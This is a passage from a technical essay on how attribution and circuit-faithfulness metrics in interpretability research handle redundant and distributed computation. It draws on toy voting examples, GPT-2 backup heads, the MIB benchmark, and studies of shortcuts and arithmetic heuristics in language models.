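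One weakness is that k counts changes regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters on the winning side, one with a single vote and another with 1,000. If the large voter can split the 1,000 votes, the small voter's responsibility is 1/2, because just one change, splitting them evenly, would make the small voter's vote decisive.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where every subset of players has a stated worth. Players join in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in worth when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. With eleven judges in favor, the claim succeeds when the sixth joins, and each judge is equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 1/11. With six in favor, the claim succeeds only when the last of them joins, so each gets 1/6. Shapley values are true shares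 because they always add up to the worth of the whole group, whereas degrees of responsibility total 11/6 for the unanimous court.

| Ruling | Effect of removing one vote | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 0 for every judge | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| 6–5 | 1 for each of the six | 1 for each of the six | 1/6 for each of the six |
| One judge decides | 1 for that judge | 1 for that judge | 1 for that judge |

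Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that every attribution method based on removing features amounts to dividing the worth of some cooperative game among the features. The methods differ in how much weight they give to each subset of features. The Shapley value uses every subset, but removing one feature from the complete input compares only the complete set and the set without that feature, where redundancy hides the feature's effect.

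*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a score that favors concentrated explanations by design. The paper repeats parts of a prompt and measures how far an attribution divides its credit among the copies, where lower is better. By that standard, an explanation that named one judge would score better than one that gave all eleven an equal share. A reader may prefer to see a repeated instruction highlighted once, but if the model used every copy, the single highlight is less accurate.

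The Shapley value also handles preemption poorly. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Neither change alone alters the decision, and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value, attributes it about equally to her gender and her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer, that her gender was the cause, by holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. Changing her gender then gets her the loan. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) applies the same technique to components of language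 models.

To hold that fact fixed, someone has to know that the bank skipped the credit check. The bank lends only to men with good credit. A second bank that checked credit first, and asked about gender only afterwards, would lend to the same people, but it would reject Alice because of her credit. Deleting inputs and watching the output cannot distinguish the two banks, so no such test could confirm which explanation is faithful.

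### Better attributions and flat curves

Responsibility and the Shapley value both give the eleven judges credit, but neither changes what happens when a researcher deletes votes. The unanimous ruling stands through five deletions and falls at the sixth, regardless of the order. If the output is 1 while the ruling stands and 0 once it falls, a correct ranking gets the following deletion scores.

| Ruling | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
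|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6–5 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| One judge decides | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Every other ranking of the eleven judges would also get 0.55 and 0.55. A researcher who stopped after five deletions would record no effect.

A better attribution does help when the parts that matter are mixed with parts that do not. Suppose the courtroom also holds 89 clerks without a vote. Single removals give all 100 people a zero, so they cannot rank them. The Shapley value puts the eleven judges first, and the ruling then falls at the sixth deletion instead of around the fiftieth. *TempShap* reports a similar benefit in forecasting data, where two Shapley-based rankings each beat a rival method on deletion tests in 24 of 27 runs. Even a perfect ranking, however, cannot make the ruling fall before the sixth deletion. With cuts at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 people, the percentages that DeYoung and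 colleagues use, it scores 0.6 for the unanimous court and 1 for a court where one judge decides.

Engineers often want systems that tolerate faults. Chockler and Halpern point out that this is possible only if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. A model that reaches its answer in several independent ways is harder to break, but its explanations score lower on comprehensiveness as a result.

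### OR and AND

In the additive models of the previous section, whatever hurt comprehensiveness hurt the sufficiency score equally. Redundancy works differently, as two further toy models from Edin and colleagues show:

OR model = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Edin and colleagues searched every removal order for the best possible scores, and the table shows how those scores arise.

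| Model and removal order | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, best comprehensiveness: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.600 |
| AND, best comprehensiveness: x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| OR, best sufficiency score: x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| AND, best sufficiency score: x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.650 |

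The OR model looks worse than the AND model on comprehensiveness but better on sufficiency, where lower is better. Because its features are redundant, removing one has little visible effect, and a few are enough to support the answer by themselves.

The two scores also reward different rankings. To get the best sufficiency score for the OR model, an explanation must rank one feature from each pair at the top, for example x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁. Deleting features in that order lowers the output by 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.325, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness score. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two metrics can conflict, as they do here.

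In both models, the Shapley values are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄, as they would be in an additive model with those weights. If an explanation ranks the features by these values, the OR model has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency score of 0.40, compared with 0.725 and 0.525 for the additive model and 0.85 and 0.65 for the AND model. Comprehensiveness is 0.20 higher than the sufficiency score in all three. In these examples, redundancy lowers both scores and conjunction raises both, whereas concentration moved them in opposite directions in the additive models. More redundancy could therefore also explain why both scores fell when Tropeano and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2.

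A small effect on a faithfulness test counts as failure when researchers remove the important parts (comprehensiveness), but as success when they keep only those parts (sufficiency). A model that weighs many overlapping cues could therefore do badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency. This complicates the charge that the metrics favor concentrated reasoning, whose second premise was that distributed computation shows small effects even when the explanation is correct.

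A judgment cannot do well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency if its cues are interchangeable. Suppose all eleven judges on a court vote in favor, and the ruling needs q votes. If we delete the votes one at a time, the ruling fails after each of the last q deletions, so comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score both equal q/11. Both are 0.09 if the ruling needs one vote, 0.55 if it needs six, and 1 if it needs all eleven. Only a court where one particular judge decides gets the best score on both, with 1 on comprehensiveness and 0.09 on sufficiency.

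### Limits of one number per feature

The previous section described infidelity, which compares the attributions with the drops in output and is fair to every additive model. Interaction limits this approach too. Take a model that outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and an explanation that credits them with a and b. Deleting either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does deleting both. The credits would match all three drops only if a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1, which is impossible. The total deletion error is

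|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|.

An absolute value is at least as large as the quantity inside it, whichever sign that quantity has. So the total is at least

(1 − a) + (1 − b) + (a + b − 1) = 1.

The lowest total error for any pair of credits is 1, and several pairs reach it, including 1/2 and 1/2, 1 and 1, and 1 and 0. By this measure, an explanation that credits only one of the two features is therefore as good as one that credits them equally. Squaring the errors, as infidelity does, makes 2/3 each the single best pair, but its total error is still 1/3. Two features joined by OR also have a minimum total of 1 with absolute errors, because the drops are then 0, 0 and 1.

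*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit for networks that build each prediction as a sum of contributions, so that the explanation is part of the model. The paper proves two lower bounds on the total error when every contribution belongs to a single feature. The first is for deletion when any number of features are joined by AND. The second is for insertion, in which the researcher adds features to a blank input, when the function is a sum of two ANDs that share some features. Both proofs express the smallest possible error as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and use its companion problem (the dual) to find an error that no attribution can go below.

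You et al. solved the programs numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results. They stated the exponential growth of the errors as two conjectures, which they did not prove.

For deletion with an even number d of features joined by AND, the minimum total error can be worked out by hand. The features play identical roles and the error is convex, so equal credits do at least as well as any others. The best credit is 2/d each, which gives a total error of one less than the number of ways to choose half of the features. That is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty, so the total does grow exponentially. But the large totals come mostly from adding up more tests, because the number of subsets a researcher can delete grows even faster. The average error per subset falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty, compared with an output drop of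 1.

Insertion gives a strange result when a model computes a single AND of its features. You et al. prove that an explanation crediting every feature with zero then has a total insertion error of at most 1. The output changes only once every feature has been added, so this explanation is wrong only for the full set.

Scoring groups of features removes the error. When features are joined by AND, the whole group gets a credit of 1, which is lost once any member is missing. This matches every drop in the output exactly. You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of m terms, each depending on its own group of features, then m groups are enough for zero deletion and insertion error. Two features joined by OR need three groups, with a credit of 1 for each feature alone and −1 for the pair. The *Sum-of-Parts* method learns the groups during training and used at most 20 in the experiments.

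Groups of features give a short explanation when the features work together in a few fixed combinations, but a vote has far more. Writing the rule "at least six of eleven" as a sum takes one term for every set of six or more judges, so an exact explanation of the unanimous ruling would need 1,024 groups.

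## Small circuits and what they leave out

An explanation that lists every combination of components able to produce an answer soon becomes too long to read, so circuit researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces what the whole network does on a task. If the network can do the task in two ways, the smallest set includes the components for only one of them.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

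To find a circuit, researchers first draw the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are attention heads, which pass information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process it at each word. A connection joins two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. Researchers then choose a narrow task. The most studied is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in 2023, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters.

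Each prompt also needs a corrupted version, for example one with "Alice" in place of the second "John", so that the sentence no longer points to Mary. Researchers run both versions and record every component's activity in each. They then cut a connection by passing the corrupted activity along it instead of the clean activity.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the search methods into three families. Greedy search cuts connections one at a time and keeps each cut if the output hardly changes. Linear estimation uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of every connection at once, then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. The third family gives each connection an adjustable switch, called a mask, and trains the switches to preserve the output while turning off as many connections as possible.

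A good circuit should be faithful, complete and small. It is faithful if it gives about the same output as the whole model when everything outside it is corrupted. It is complete if it includes everything that matters to the task. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two responded alike. A complete circuit should pass this test for any subset of its components, but a circuit of 30 components has about a billion subsets. Chen and colleagues therefore follow later work and remove the whole circuit from the model, then check whether performance on the task collapses.

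### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can swap activities in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt one component's activity. If the output changes, the component was necessary. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one component's clean activity. If the model then gives the right answer, that component was sufficient. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising.

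Chen and colleagues use a toy network with four inputs to show what this misses. B1 is on if A1 and A2 are both on, B2 is on if A3 or A4 is on, and the output C is B1 + B2. All four inputs are on in the clean run, so C is 2, and off in the corrupted run, so C is 0.

| Input changed | C after corrupting it in the clean run | C after restoring it in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
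| A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A4 | 2 | 1 |

B1 turns on only if A1 and A2 are both on, while B2 needs only one of A3 and A4. Corrupting one input at a time therefore reveals A1 and A2 but misses A3 and A4, because either of them can keep B2 on without the other. Restoring one input at a time reveals only A3 and A4, because neither A1 nor A2 can turn B1 on alone.

Greedy search does a little better than the table suggests. Corrupting A3 changes nothing, so the search leaves it corrupted. Corrupting A4 as well then lowers C to 1, so the search keeps A4. If it had started with A4, it would have kept A3. A trained mask also keeps one of the two, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Linear estimation gives both a score of zero and drops both, so its circuit outputs 1 instead of 2.

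Keeping only A1, A2 and A4 loses no faithfulness, because they produce the full output of 2. Adding A3 would make the circuit larger without changing the output, so any search that rewards small size will drop it. Chen and colleagues prove that, in networks built from such gates, the smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness includes every connection into an AND and every connection whose effect is additive, but only one connection into each OR.

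Both completeness tests detect the missing branch. In the first, removing A4 from both the circuit and the full network makes the circuit output 1 and the network output 2. In the second, removing the circuit's three inputs from the network leaves A3 on, so C is still 1.

However, the two tests can give different results. Removing A1, A3 and A4 from the network brings C down to 0, so those three pass the removal test perfectly. But by themselves they produce an output of only 1, because A1 cannot switch B1 on without A2. They would fail Wang and colleagues' test even with nothing removed, since their output already differs from the full network's. Only the full set of four inputs passes both tests.

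Searching in both directions finds all four. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR. If both find it, its effect adds to the others, as with the connections from B1 and B2 to C. But a greedy noising search keeps one branch of each OR, so that branch can appear in both searches and look additive. Connections also get the wrong label if one search keeps many more of them than the other, so Chen and colleagues have both searches keep about the same number.

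### Circuits that vary between runs

Chen and colleagues tried the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks, one method from each family, and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined search also gave more consistent results across 30 runs of each search with different random seeds. On the indirect object task, pairs of 5,000-connection circuits from the noising search differed on about 510 more connections than pairs from the combined search.

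On that task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components that do the same job, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from components with different jobs. This would be expected if OR gates join backup components. It is less clear how common OR gates are, because greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, whereas masks found far more additive ones.

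The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined ones are better. It also means that one cannot tell from a faithfulness score whether a circuit has left out redundant branches.

Redundancy may also explain why a single task can have many good circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a sequence of words, but the words ranged from rare to common. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, as if the model handled them separately, yet connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to recover at least 99% of their performance.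 Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one circuit from a family of interchangeable ones. Calling this circuit "the circuit" for a task makes the computation look more concentrated than it is.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The indirect object circuit contains a real case of redundancy. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. Researchers measure the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by the logit margin, the gap between its raw scores for the two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average margin of 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, or about 11%.

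The margin holds up because eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensate. Their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda described a simpler cause for some of the repair. Language models contain normalization steps that divide the signal by its size, so removing one component can change the scale of everything that remains.

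Whether a circuit should include the backups depends on what the circuit is for. On an ordinary prompt the backups contribute 0.57 to the margin, so a circuit without them omits only part of what happened. But people also use circuits to predict what will happen if they change the model. If an engineer deleted the three name movers to stop GPT-2 from completing names, it would still complete them.

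The published circuit also has problems that go beyond backups. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits. They tested whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, whether the model loses all information about the task when the circuit is removed, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. Two circuits that engineers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect object circuit failed them all, so it omits something relevant to the task and includes unnecessary connections.

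### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like a component that has nothing to do with the task. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each component twice. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components, such as the three name movers. The score for another component u is

score(u) = E(change from removing u after S is gone) − E(change from removing u while S is present).

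E is the size of the change in the model's output. To compute it, Gong and colleagues calculate the variance of the changes in raw score across all possible next words, weighting each word by the probability the intact model gave it. They then average this variance over prompts and positions.

The toy network shows why the subtraction helps identify backups. Suppose S is A3 and the effect of a removal is how far C falls. Removing A4 has no effect while A3 is present but lowers C by 1 once A3 is gone, so A4, the backup, scores 1. Removing A1 lowers C by 1 whether or not A3 is present, so A1 scores 0 even though it is important. A component unrelated to the task also scores 0.

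In GPT-2 small, the method had to pick out the eight documented backup heads from 141 candidates. Gong and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the score uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score from the model without the name movers | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation, which compares the two | 0.941 |

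The result depended on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most closely matched the damage done by the name movers. With these sets as S, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Rescaling did not explain the result, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization steps fixed.

The high AUC is less surprising because researchers originally identified the backups with a similar before-and-after comparison. A score closer to that original procedure reaches 0.971, although it requires specifying the two candidate names. A better check is to remove the name movers and freeze the selected heads at their normal activity, so that those heads cannot compensate. Freezing the method's top eight heads removed 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

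Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the selected heads makes a circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, measured how much margin each lost, and took the difference as the circuit's incompleteness. For the primary circuit, it was 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, lower than the full documented circuit's 0.30. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50.

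A cruder selection method reduced incompleteness even further, to 0.18. It used the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effects before the removal. Yet freezing those heads reduced the margin by only 0.03, so they were not the ones compensating for the removal. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal without containing the components that produce that response.

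The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with measured repair in twelve other cases and found a positive rank correlation in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads improved circuits for copying repeated text more than adding random heads did. The selected heads improved the circuits more than the next-strongest copying heads did in five of the eight models.

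### How the ablation method changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disconnect the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- what activity to put in their place
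- whether to do this at every word or only at certain positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit margin. They ablated whole components outside the circuit at specific word positions, replacing their activity with an average. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. When they ablated connections at specific word positions, the median was well over 100%, although this setup most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as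 did using activity from another prompt instead of an average.

The score even depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit also scored substantially higher when they calculated percentages first. Its scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

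They argue that the correct circuit is undefined until someone specifies the ablation method. Their example is a tiny hand-built model that reports what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every prompt. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing its activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out.

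Bayat Makou and colleagues found a related problem in how researchers count connections. Many studies describe a circuit as a set of specific connections but test it with every connection that leaves the chosen components. This made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only the listed connections.

None of this obviously favors concentrated computation. But changing the method can greatly change a score, so a comparison between two models' circuits means little unless the researchers tested both the same way.

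### Scores averaged over circuit sizes

A single circuit's score also depends on how large the researcher allows it to be. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by testing each method at ten sizes. The circuits contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. At each size the benchmark computes

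f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a changed prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the model's preference gets 0, and one that matches the model gets 1.

The benchmark computes two scores from the curve of f against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The curve joins the ten points with straight lines, so a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network still gets a CPR of 0.25, from the line between 50% and 100%, and a CMD of 0.75. The benchmark's random rankings score close to these values.

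Suppose a task uses some share of the connections, each contributing equally, and the rest contribute nothing. A perfect ranking puts the useful connections first, so f rises in a straight line until the circuit includes all of them, then stays at 1. Applying the benchmark's rule to its ten circuit sizes gives the following scores.

| Share of connections the task uses | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
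| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.950 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.249 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.499 |

So a task spread over many connections scores worse, even though the ranking contains no mistakes. The formulas are nearly the same as for deletion scores. With many connections whose effects are all helpful and add together, CPR is close to 1/2 + G/2 and CMD is close to 1/2 − G/2, where G is again the Gini coefficient.

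In real networks, some connections push against the right answer. If the helpful connections add 3 to the preference and the harmful ones subtract 2, the full model has a preference of 1, and a circuit of only helpful connections has an f of 3. This overshoot raises CPR, which can exceed 1, but counts as an error in CMD. A low CMD therefore requires the circuit to include the harmful connections in about the right proportion.

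Redundancy is the other departure. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same computation, each using 10% of the connections, and its output follows whichever copy is more complete. A ranking that lists all of one copy before the other reaches an f of 1 at 10% and gets a CMD of 0.049. A ranking that alternates between the copies reaches 1 only at 20% and gets 0.099. The second ranking gives a better idea of how the network works because it treats the copies alike, but it scores worse, since small circuits score best when they leave out one of the copies.

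Mueller and colleagues say they cannot predict the best and worst possible scores for a real network. As with raw deletion scores, researchers can therefore compare methods on one model and task, but differences between tasks are hard to interpret.

### Benchmark results

The benchmark covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The table gives the best score from any method in the original benchmark on Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested and the only one with results on every task. The best CPR and the best CMD sometimes come from different methods.

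| Task | Best CMD | Best CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Science, challenge | 0.18 | 0.98 |

CMD is worst on the science questions. If the ranking were perfect and all the useful connections contributed equally, a CMD of 0.18 would mean that the task used about 30% of the connections. But the method might instead have ranked the connections badly, and CMD doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern also differs between models. For Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google, the best CMD was 0.04 on easy science questions and 0.06 on multiple choice.

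The best method on average was a version of linear estimation that measures the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. It often beat ablating each connection in turn, which takes more compute. On indirect objects, ablating each connection gave the best CMD for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where the best method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that ablation did worse because it used fewer examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together; an OR gate would cause this second problem.

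Neither CPR nor CMD measures completeness. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure it automatically in ordinary models, so they added a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. The method with the best average on CPR and CMD reached an AUC of 0.71, behind several methods that had done worse on those scores. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the method that finds the most faithful small circuits may not be the best at finding all the right connections.

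*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 2025 competition on circuits, which three teams entered with eight methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods and raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for the benchmark's best method on average. Another team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. Its method did well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly on Qwen-2.5, with 0.57. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

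The remaining team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), worked on how to choose connections once each has a score. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* reports that 9.1% of the connections they scored in GPT-2 small switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the indirect object data. For one metric they filtered out unstable connections, and for the other they required a minimum share of helpful ones. They also replaced greedy selection with an optimizer that finds the connected set with the highest total score. This raised the totals considerably, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On the public test data for GPT-2 small, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

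Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores for individual connections are still inaccurate. Interaction between components could produce the same result even if the scores were accurate, because a backup's value depends on whether the circuit already contains the component it replaces. Entrants had little reason to look for backups, since the competition's two main metrics do not reward them and the published results leave out every entry's score on the model with the known circuit.

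## Whether shortcuts are concentrated and correct computation distributed

Tests that favor concentrated computation will favor shortcuts only if shortcuts are more concentrated than correct computation. Researchers sometimes assume they are. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, expected a model that takes a shortcut to rely mainly on isolated words, and wrote that "proper classification should involve all tokens" (the words and word fragments a model reads). *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) builds a similar assumption into its definition of a shortcut, which rules out shortcuts spread over the reasoning steps. It classes a training example as a shortcut if learning from it does not carry over to other problems and the learning signal falls mainly on the final answer instead of the reasoning steps.

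A computation can be concentrated in the input, if it depends on only a few words, or in the network, if it uses only a few components. The table sorts examples by how concentrated they are in the network.

| | Correct | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Ending a string of code with the matching quotation mark | Judging a film review by an actor's name |
| Distributed | Recalling a fact by adding up several partial clues | Memorizing the answers to a parity problem |

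### An example of each combination

A Python string can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks, as long as the two marks match. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a small language model picks the closing mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit follows the correct rule and has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

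Eshuijs and colleagues gave GPT-2 a shortcut by training it to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive test reviews was 84% with the original actor's name and 54% with the name linked to negative reviews. The effect depended mainly on one attention head near the output, and to a lesser extent on two others and the first feed-forward layer. Copying this circuit's activity into runs with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy.

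So a few components carried over half of that shortcut. But the researchers had chosen a single name as the cue, so the shortcut was already concentrated in the input. Other shortcuts are less concentrated. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) sorts the shortcuts in earlier studies into occurrences of particular terms, styles and concepts. A stylistic cue, like the outbreak clinic's turns of phrase, can be spread throughout a text.

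Factual recall can be both correct and distributed. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, even ones that don't answer the question. Others read "country" and promote many countries, regardless of the building. A third group does both, and the feed-forward layers promote countries in general. Suppose the first group adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins with 4 points, although either group alone would have produced a tie.

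This computation is distributed in the network but not in the prompt, where two phrases supply nearly all the evidence. Even when a computation is distributed, removing one part can still change the answer. Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, subtracts 1.5, and answers yes if the total is above zero. The number 12 scores 0.5. Removing either addition lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to no, so both are necessary.

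*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) gives an older example of a distributed shortcut, in a much simpler network. The network's input was a string of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of three of the numbers, and the network had to learn which three. It soon got all 1,000 training examples right but did no better than chance on new strings. Much later in training, its accuracy on new strings jumped to 100%.

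Merrill and colleagues counted the neurons in use by removing those with the smallest weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. The count fell by orders of magnitude around the jump, ending at six of the layer's 1,000 neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. The early network fits the definition of a shortcut because it was right on familiar data and failed elsewhere. It was also much less concentrated than the network that had learned the rule, so a test that favored concentration would have favored the correct network.

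Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to a penalty on large weights during training. Other networks may memorize in a more concentrated way. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites work that located a model's memorization of atypical examples in a small subset of its neurons.

### The bag of heuristics

Arithmetic in language models is hard to place in the table. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, rather than a step-by-step procedure like the one children learn at school. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

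Such rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so it gets the highest score, although no single rule is enough to identify it.

This arithmetic mechanism is concentrated by the share of neurons involved, but it is better described as distributed because each neuron's contribution is small and partly replaceable. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. The circuit covers 16 layers, so each arithmetic operation uses 3,200 neurons, and each neuron adds only a little to the right answer's score. Removing every neuron that followed one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The other rules made up for some of the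 loss.

It is less clear whether the computation is correct. Each rule is sound, since 158 does lie between 150 and 180, but together the rules fail on some problems that a proper algorithm would solve. Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the models had too few rules for those problems. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the problems the models got wrong than to those they got right, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

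The bag of heuristics resembles holistic judgment, but it is the worse method for arithmetic. A person subtracting on paper follows a few steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. Favoring reasoning in which every step matters would be reasonable here, but it would be a poor way to judge a diagnosis based on overlapping symptoms.

### Simplicity bias

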